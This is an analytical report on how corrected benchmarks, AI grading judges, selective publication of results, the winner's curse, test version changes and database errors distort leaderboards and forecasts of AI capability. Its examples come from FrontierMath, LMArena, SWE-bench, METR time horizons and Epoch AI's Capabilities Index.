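Epoch AI says that scores on FrontierMath v2 are higher across the board and that rankings are similar, but its announcement doesn't list scores before and after the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for two systems. These figures are second-hand, since the post relies on other sites, including the aggregator LM Council.

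| System | v1 | v2 | Expected from the correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 35.4% | 72.5% | 57% |

The last column divides the v1 score by 0.62, the share of Tier 4 problems without errors. This assumes that the system failed every faulty problem in v1 and would solve the repaired ones as often as the others. The estimate is close to the corrected score for the co-mathematician but 15 points too low for GPT-5.5, so the correction accounts for perhaps 22 of the 37 points GPT-5.5 gained.

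The problem counts also suggest that the corrections alone don't explain the rise. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems in v1 and about 29 or 30 of the 41 in v2, a gain of 12 or 13, but Epoch corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier. For the corrections to explain this gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve practically all of the repaired problems while still failing many that had been sound all along. Some of the rise is probably chance, since the v2 score has a margin of error of 7 points. The model may also have changed, because Epoch's v1 data for Tiers 1–3 includes a "GPT 5.5 pre", which looks like a pre-release version.

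The two systems stayed in the same order, but the gap between them shrank from about 13 points to 3, when the correction alone should have widened it to about 20. One possible reason is that the co-mathematician's v1 run had no limit on computing power, unlike the other models' runs. At the top of Tiers 1–3, LM Council puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.7 points, or two problems, whereas Epoch puts Fable 5 first. "Similar rankings" therefore fairly describes the broad order, but readers can't tell from it which model leads.

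Comparisons are even less clear for older models. In November 2025, Epoch increased the token budget tenfold but reran only some of the recent, high-scoring models. In a test of the larger budget, GPT-5's score at medium effort rose from 25% to 29% on the same problems. If a forecaster compares an older v1 score with a v2 score, the difference may reflect the larger budget as well as the corrections.

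### Wrong labels and a weak judge

Researchers knew about faulty test sets long before FrontierMath. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller published *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a study of 10 widely used sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged examples whose official label looked wrong to a trained model, and crowdworkers checked them. The study estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. (Digital Applied applies Epoch's comparison with ImageNet to the 42% error rate, but Epoch made it about the much lower rate of 1 in 20.)

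These errors could favour the stronger models. On the mislabelled images, larger models often reproduced the official mistake, so they did worse than smaller ones once people had corrected the labels. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. On FrontierMath, by contrast, a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key by accident, because the answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions.

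Even with a correct answer key, a person or program has to decide whether a model's answer matches it. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician checked every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for automatic scoring, for example because they asked for a proof or needed a missing picture.

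In one case, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that a problem's picture was missing, and the AI judge marked this as wrong. Another problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in a contest's problem statements. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the expected answer and got credit. Unanswerable questions usually lower scores, but they don't set a strict upper limit.

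Ballon and colleagues then had two AI judges grade the same answers from five models to the 4,181 untagged problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Google's Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher.

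The two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. The sample covers only GPT-5, which is made by the same company as GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, which makes favouritism less likely.

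In 14 of the 100 cases, the mathematicians found an error in the dataset that the two rounds of cleaning had missed, so a corrected benchmark may need correcting again. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a top score of 100% on v2, for GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026. That is some reassurance about Tier 4, because no model could get that score if any of the private problems it faced were still unanswerable.

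### What to do with the old entries

The cheapest repair is to regrade stored answers, which works if only the scoring was wrong. Epoch did this for one of the two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The other problem's statement was wrong, so the models had answered the wrong question, and Epoch reran the corrected problem on every model with a score above 10%. Skipping the weaker models saved money with little loss of accuracy, because they were unlikely to solve it.

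Sometimes it is reasonable to leave old scores unchanged. Epoch also corrected one of the public sample problems, which several models had solved as written but were marked wrong on. It didn't update those scores because the public problems only illustrate the benchmark.

For FrontierMath v2, Epoch relabelled the old results and moved them to separate pages marked "(v1, old)". According to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it then ran "a selection of notable models" on the new version. Models with scores on both versions help link the two scales, but a trend fitted only to v2 will lack many older and weaker models. Nobody can run some of these models any more, so deleting the v1 scores would make that gap permanent.

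Epoch AI keeps old models in its capabilities index by rescaling their v1 scores, but it applies the same proportional correction to every score. In the GPT-5.5 example, the rescaled score missed the new one by 15 points. New FrontierMath scores can also slightly change the index values of models whose own data haven't changed, because Epoch fits the index to all the data at once.

### What happens to copies of version 1

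Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global issues, copied Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores on 11 June 2026, one day before v2 came out. The archived chart, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), has no version number in its title. Epoch AI's index data used the name "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private", but in the copy this name appears only in a long description. The copy also shortens model names, so "Claude Opus 4 (Nov 2025)" is presumably Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who tried to replace the old scores by matching names would miss some models.

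Our World in Data's chart is set to update every 31 days, so it could remain out of date for about a month even if everything worked as intended. Scores reported by developers may never be corrected. The FrontierMath list at LLM Stats has 14 results, all reported by the models' developers, including 47.6% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI released that model three months before v2, so the score is presumably from v1. Unless OpenAI publishes a new result, LLM Stats has no corrected developer score to copy.

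LLM Reference has a field for the benchmark's version, which is much better practice. However, it ranks a v1 score for GPT-5.5 Pro in the same list as v2 scores, so a forecaster who downloads only names and scores will mix the two. In the example with 30% unanswerable problems, the true rise is 30 points. A series that stays on the old version shows a rise of 21 points, and one that switches from the old version to the new one shows a rise of 48 points, from 42% to 90%.

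Outdated links can also mislead someone who checks the entries. Epoch AI's address for Tier 4 without a version number now opens *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An auditor who follows that link from a correctly copied v1 entry may find a different score and wrongly record an extraction error. If the compiler stored the benchmark's version and the date of the copy, the auditor could look up the old page instead.

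## Which results get recorded, and are they enough to fit a trend?

Developers usually test a model before anyone else can, and they can publish only the results from benchmarks on which it did well. Nobody can correct the unpublished results the way Epoch could correct the FrontierMath scores it had on file. Other parties rarely fill the gap, since 98% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues audited had results from only one party.

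Compilers and forecasters then select again. Epoch keeps the highest score when a model has several, and a frontier series keeps the highest score across all models. Each of these steps picks a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy numbers is too high on average. Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good variants of a model, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then on average

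$$\text{best score} = \text{true score} + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. With a σ of two points, picking the best of 10 variants adds about three points to the published score without any improvement in the model.

### Private tests on LMArena

The best-known case is LMArena, which let companies enter unreleased models in its public voting under code names and published a score only for the model a company went on to release. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's votes from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the site's leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference version, the model that became public after the 27 private tests reached second place.

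The two sides disagree about how much a company gains this way. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points to the best rating, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena, now called Arena, replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

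The formula explains much of this disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a σ of about 5, close to the 6 points that chance alone produces when evenly matched models get 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies a σ of about 27, so those simulated variants probably differ in quality as well as luck. Choosing the best of them is partly legitimate, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a variant may be better only at winning votes. Singh and colleagues also point out that customers aren't guaranteed to get the version on the leaderboard.

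*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, were submitted to see whether a company could gain by publishing only the best score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

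Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that Cohere tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, since hiding the other scores makes cherry-picking possible.

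Arena's best argument is that new votes dilute the bias. If the site pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after another 2,000. For developers that had tested more than 10 models at once, Arena planned to mark scores as "provisional" until each had 2,000 new votes. But on a fixed benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, a lucky score stays in the record unless someone else reruns the model.

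Leaderboards also stop collecting results for some models. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that voters no longer see gets no new votes, so its rating reflects the prompts and opponents of an earlier period. That makes ratings from different years harder to compare.

### Luck in the winning score

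A top score can be too high even if every developer publishes everything. Benchmarks contain a limited number of tasks, and the model in first place is often one that those particular tasks happened to suit. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size by drawing new, smaller benchmarks from the existing one:

1. They draw tasks at random, allowing repeats. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks from its 500.
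2. They rank all the models on the drawn tasks and subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
3. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and scale the result down, because a smaller set of tasks is noisier than the full one.

Each draw scores all the models on the same tasks, so the method accounts for their tendency to fail the same ones. The draws have to be smaller than the benchmark because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, is unreliable when models are nearly tied. It treats tiny leads in the real table as genuine.

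The study covers 14 benchmarks. In seven of them, the adjustment took more than one point off the winner's score.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 4 of 81 |
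| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 of 14 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 2 of 81 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 6 of 41 |

The last column counts models that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leader. For each model, the researchers find a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws, and they put models in the same tier if their ranges share a rank. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier. The exceptions were Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks and LiveBench as a whole.

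On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place at 79.2% in February 2026, and the adjustment lowers both to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The leading tier had 13 of the 173 entries when the ranges covered 80% of the draws, and 29 when they covered 99%. The count of seven benchmarks also depends slightly on the settings, since the adjustment for SWE-bench Verified was 1.1 to 1.2 points in a sensitivity check in the same paper.

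Two tests support the adjustment. When the researchers picked winners on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulated benchmarks where they knew the true scores, it reduced the error from 1.41 points to 0.21. Adding tasks to a benchmark also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

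The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each of them as evidence of progress. Inflation affects a fitted trend less. If every record is inflated by 0.9 points, the differences between records are still correct, so the trend line is too high but has the right slope. The slope is wrong only if the inflation changes over time, for example because more models are crowding near the top.

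The adjustment also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues explicitly leave out selective reporting, contamination and variation between repeated runs of the same model. If a developer publishes only the best of 10 variants, the adjustment can't detect the resulting bias, because the other nine scores aren't in the table.

### Costa's audit of the forecasting record

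Costa planned to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support this and audited the data instead. As of 12 August 2026, the audit covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight) and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections.

The plan had required two numbers for each system. One was training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it. The other was its time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI models. If a task takes a person time *t*, METR models the chance that an AI completes it as

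$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work, since models usually finish much faster than people.

Every system in the audit had a compute estimate or a horizon, but only seven had both. All the open-weight systems had compute estimates, and none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Costa argues that a forecaster can't treat these gaps as random, because they depend on what companies disclose and when. A forecaster could fit a line through the seven complete cases, but it could reflect better algorithms or changes in testing as easily as more compute.

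Open-weight systems are absent partly because of how Costa built the record. METR added several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They are probably missing because Costa used only horizons from version 1.1 of METR's test. Including them would increase the number of complete cases but would mix two versions of the test.

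Many forecasters plot scores against release dates, which are public, and don't need compute estimates at all. Costa accepts that such forecasts can be useful. They run into the audit's other main finding, which is that most of the measurements come from one place. After setting aside the release dates, Costa counted 71 quantitative events, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR. The audit expresses this as an effective number of sources:

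$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} = 1.85$$

where *s* is each source's share of the events. Sixteen sources appear, but the record is about as concentrated as if two had supplied everything equally.

This probably overstates METR's share. The audit records both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of METR's events. METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, so they are hardly separate measurements. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 events, or 58%. Costa also classes 76.1% of the events as "laboratory releases", but that figure has to include METR's results, so it doesn't mean AI companies reported three quarters of the data.

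Even with METR's share at 58%, a mistake in its tasks or statistics would affect most of the record. Checking the numbers against Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which presents the same measurements, wouldn't reveal the mistake. Its agreement with METR confirms only that Epoch copied them correctly.

### Linking two versions of a test

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January 2026 update of METR's test from version 1.0 to 1.1. The test grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and moved to different testing software. It remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, because companies had withdrawn some of the others, some needed a lot of extra work to run, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

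To continue an old series with new scores, a forecaster has to link the versions, which means using models that took both to place the scores on one scale. Costa fits

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta\,\log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

This β is the slope of the link and is unrelated to the β in METR's curve. If the slope is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the line on a forecaster's chart moves up or down but the growth rate stays the same. With any other slope, the new version stretches or compresses the scale, which changes the growth rate even if the models are the same.

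METR's comparison of old and new estimates gives both figures for seven of the 14 remeasured models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
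| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Costa estimates a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390) from seven models, probably the same ones. At that slope, a doubling on the old version would be a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. The same regression on the January figures in the table gives 1.26. The estimates probably differ because Costa collected the data after METR fixed a statistical mistake in March.

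The slope depends almost entirely on GPT-4. Among the five newer models in the table it is only 1.03, although five models are too few to estimate it precisely. Costa left out each model in turn to check that no single one drives the result, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check misses the dependence on GPT-4 because there are two versions of it, and when one is left out, the other keeps the slope from changing much.

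With so few models, the link can reliably detect only a large change of scale. Costa calculates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. To detect a 10% difference as reliably, METR would need about 31 shared models, if their scores were as noisy and spread out as those of the seven. METR had only 33 models on version 1.0, so it would have had to rerun nearly all of them, including those that companies had withdrawn. It would need fewer if it chose models from across the whole range of scores.

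Costa's second example links MMLU with MMLU-Pro through six models. The slope is 0.976 when scores are converted to log odds, 1.312 when they are left as percentages, and 1.984 when they are converted to logarithms. The first slope is close to 1, which suggests a simple shift between the benchmarks, but with six models the statistical test had only a 6% chance of detecting a departure that small. Detecting a 10% change would take about 23 models. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two benchmarks may not measure exactly the same thing.

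The audit is one person's work, and Costa chose the systems partly because they had the data the original forecast needed, so its percentages don't describe AI systems in general. The regressions are simple and treat the old scores as exact. Errors in the old scores usually make a fitted slope too shallow, so the true change of scale could be larger than 1.206, although the two versions share many tasks and some of their errors will match. Costa also had no access to companies' private test results. The finding about small samples is the best supported, since the 14 models METR remeasured are fewer than half of the 31 the calculation requires.

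### What the version change did to METR's trend

METR compared the two versions and found that the results depended heavily on the period chosen. From 2019 onwards, horizons doubled every 196 days on both, but this agreement means little because METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old results in both trends. From 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 165 days on the old version and 131 on the new one. That is a 21% shorter doubling time, which makes growth 26% faster, rather than the 20% METR reports.

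In this update, METR only remeasured existing models. GPT-4's horizon went down and GPT-5's went up, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new rate may well be the better estimate, but the difference between the rates doesn't show that AI progress sped up. Some readers still took the faster rate as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put the new rate at about 10-fold a year, called the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update.

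Changing the software mattered less on average, though not for every model. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with METR's original software to 164 with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a possible reason why GPT-4's horizon moved so much. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A small change in measured ability can therefore shift a horizon in that range a long way, and the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 are in it. Going from three minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart doesn't mean that ability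 is rising at a constant rate.

### How much the time horizons can support

METR (2026) warned in January against treating horizons as precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on version 1.0, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note METR published, it matters little whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

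A few tasks can decide a model's result. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that the frontier moved from about one hour to four in 2025, and that version 1.0 had only 14 tasks in that range. METR (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose details were public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

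The statistical mistake that METR fixed in March was a bigger problem for fitting a trend. A term in the calculation had made every success curve too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Because the error grew with capability, it had made the trend slightly too steep.

METR's record is also selective, but in a different way from LMArena's. METR publishes every estimate it considers reliable once a model is public, but it tests only some models and warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable ones. When METR last updated the page in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a horizon estimate. Gaps like these make the frontier look lower or later than it was, the opposite of what cherry-picking does. By that update,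 METR was also warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The long-run trend can hold despite most of these problems because it covers such a wide range of horizons. With a doubling time of 196 days, horizons double about 11 times in six years. If the last model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, that adds or removes one doubling, which changes the average rate by roughly 9%. At the faster rate of one doubling every 131 days, horizons double fewer than three times in a year, so the same error changes that year's rate by more than a third. METR accordingly defends the long-run slope rather than any one model's horizon.

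*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, mostly supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time. It also kept METR's tasks, so it didn't test the kind of change that moved the post-2023 doubling time by 21%.

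METR has since updated its tasks again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Forecasters who want to extend the old series will again need to link it to the new results. The Newsroom America article also gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but that plot showed seven. Four months is close to the version 1.1 rate for models since 2023.

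## How far does an error in the database move a forecast?

Most wrong entries barely affect a forecast, because an index averages them with other scores before anyone fits a trend. A few can move the forecast date by months. The effect depends on which model and benchmark the entry belongs to, and on whether other entries have the same error. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient test case because Epoch AI publishes the formula.

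### How the index turns many scores into one

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise from there. Epoch compares WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

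Nobody knows C, D or a in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together:

1. It rescales scores to allow for guessing and for known error rates, such as FrontierMath's.
2. For each model and benchmark, it keeps the highest score across settings such as thinking effort. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it combines results only from models with the same name and release date, which should keep the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet apart.
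3. It drops any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Models that pass keep all of their scores, including those near 0% or 100%.
4. It searches for combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the recorded scores likely. The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a wide range of possible values and produces thousands of plausible combinations instead of one best answer. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is.
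5. It shifts and stretches each combination so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's published ECI is its average across the combinations, with a 90% interval.

Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit, so a rising trend in the results isn't something that Epoch assumed.

According to Epoch AI's staff profile *Alexander Barry*, the report on the recent switch to the Bayesian method is dated 4 November 2026, and one reason for the switch was better-justified uncertainty estimates. The older method, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses for separate mathematics and software indexes, chooses the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and recorded scores. The published growth rate of 14 points a year predates the switch.

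### One wrong entry

Suppose a model really scored 50% on a benchmark and a compiler recorded 60%. Solving the formula for C shows how much extra capability the wrong score implies:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{a}\left[\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right] = \frac{0.405}{a}$$

That comes to 5.1 points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 1.9 points on one with ARC-AGI's. At 15 points a year, 5.1 points would be four months of progress.

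A model needs at least four scores to be in the index, so no single score determines its ECI. If a model has four similar benchmarks that count equally, an error in one score shrinks to about a quarter, which is 1.3 points at the shallow slope and 0.5 at the steep one. With 10 such benchmarks, it shrinks to a tenth.

However, benchmarks with different slopes don't count equally. A steep benchmark separates models more sharply, so it has more influence on the estimate of a model's capability. If two benchmarks are equally noisy and the model scores near 50% on both, their weights are proportional to the squares of their slopes, and ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. For a model with two steep benchmarks like ARC-AGI and two shallow ones like WeirdML, the ten-point error raises its ECI by about 0.8 points if it is on a steep benchmark and 0.3 if it is on a shallow one, even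 though the steep benchmark's error is smaller when each benchmark is considered alone.

Because the index takes the highest score for each model and benchmark, scores that are wrongly high are more likely to affect it than scores that are wrongly low. If a database holds a correct 50% and a wrong 60% for the same model and benchmark, the index uses the 60%. If the wrong score is 40%, the index uses the correct 50% and the error has no effect.

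A false zero, such as a missing score entered as 0%, can be much worse. If a model scores 50% on four benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope and has a false zero on a fifth, its ECI would fall by about 2 points under the old least-squares method. Under the new method it would fall by about 6 points, because the distribution used makes scores very close to zero extremely unlikely for a model of middling ability. The 6-point figure assumes that each benchmark has a noise level of 0.1, the middle of Epoch's initial range. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because the false zero would also raise the estimated noise of that benchmark and so reduce its weight.

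Some errors barely change the models' estimated capabilities. If an awkward prompt lowers every model's score on one benchmark, the fit mostly accounts for this by raising the benchmark's estimated difficulty. That works only if the error affects all the models on that benchmark. When a tester improves the setup and reruns only some models, as Epoch did on SWE-bench Verified, a single difficulty value can't fit both the rerun models and the rest.

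Duplicates are another risk, because a database that holds one set of results under two names gives those results double weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, warns that splitting a benchmark in two has the same effect. Epoch avoids double-counting FrontierMath by using only the newer score when a model has scores on both versions.

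### Errors in the two anchor models

The ECI values of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed, so errors in their benchmark scores change the ECI values of all the other models instead.

If errors made GPT-5 look one point more capable than it is, the measured gap between it and the other anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would be 21 points. Epoch's scale fixes that gap at 20, so every distance on the scale would shrink by about 5%. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 160.9, and the frontier's growth would slow from 14 points a year to 13.3. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked one point too capable instead, the measured gap would be 19 points, and growth would rise to 14.7 points a year.

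The model anchored at 130 is also the one with the ambiguous name. Its October version scored 134.29, so if a database filed all of that version's results under the June version, the gap between the anchors would shrink from 20 points to 15.7. Rescaling that gap to 20 would raise the growth rate from 14 points a year to almost 18. A complete mix-up is unlikely, and Epoch lists the two versions separately, but a partial one would also raise the growth rate.

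The published intervals don't reflect the risk of an error in the anchors. Epoch AI explains that the anchors have no uncertainty, and that the other models' intervals describe their position relative to the anchors. Whether an anchor error matters also depends on the question. It changes the forecast date for the frontier reaching an ECI of 190, but not for the frontier passing a particular benchmark's difficulty, because the error stretches model scores and benchmark difficulties by the same factor.

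### The same error in different places

Suppose a frontier series has eight quarterly records over two years and rises by exactly 15 points a year. A forecaster fits a straight line to estimate when the frontier will be 30 points above today's correct level. With perfect data, the forecast is 24 months from now.

If the record at time *tᵢ* is too high by δ, the fitted growth rate changes by

$$\Delta\text{slope} = \frac{(t_i-\bar t)\,\delta}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

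where *t̄* is the average date of the records. An error near the middle of the series has almost no effect on the slope, while one at either end has the most. The error also moves the line up or down, so the forecast starts from a different level. The table shows both effects for an error of +5 points.

| Where the error is | Growth per year | Months to target | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
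| Nowhere | 15.0 | 24.0 | – |
| Latest record | 16.7 | 20.1 | 4 months earlier |
| Fourth record | 14.8 | 24.0 | Under two days later |
| First record | 13.3 | 27.8 | 4 months later |
| All eight records | 15.0 | 20.0 | 4 months earlier |
| Growing evenly from 0 in the first to 5 in the latest | 17.9 | 16.8 | 7 months earlier |

When all eight records are too high, the growth rate is correct but the forecast date is four months too early, because the frontier seems closer to the target than it is. Checking only the slope would miss this error. The error would cancel if the target were set at 30 points above the recorded level, but not if it came from outside the series, such as a human expert's score.

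The ECI fixes GPT-5, which is on its frontier, at 150, so an error common to every model cancels out, but errors that affect newer models more remain. For example, newer models often come with several levels of thinking effort, so keeping the highest score inflates their results more.

The same exercise can be repeated with real data from Epoch AI, which lists 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. A straight line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year. Adding 5 points to the score of the latest model, Claude Fable 5, raises the slope to 15.3 points a year and brings the forecast date for another 30 points forward by just under three months. The effect is smaller than in the made-up series because the real one has more records.

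Small errors can also change which models are on the list of record-setting models. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.29 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, missed the record by 0.89. If an error had added one point to its score, it would have joined the list at about 162.6. Because that is still below the trend line for its release date, the error would have slightly lowered the fitted growth rate, to about 13.9 points a year, even though it raised the score.

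The frontier can also go a long time without a new record. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The frontier for most of 2023 therefore depends on GPT-4's scores alone.

### Random errors and shared errors

Random copying errors affect the forecast much less than the table might suggest. Suppose that 4% of entries are wrong, the upper end of the range for careful compilers based on biology databases. Suppose also that each wrong score is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, and that each model has 10 similar benchmarks with a slope of 0.15. One wrong entry then moves a model's ECI by about 0.27 points, but most models have no wrong entry. Across all models, the root-mean-square error in ECI is 0.17 points. Errors of that size across the eight quarterly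 records typically move the forecast date by about a week.

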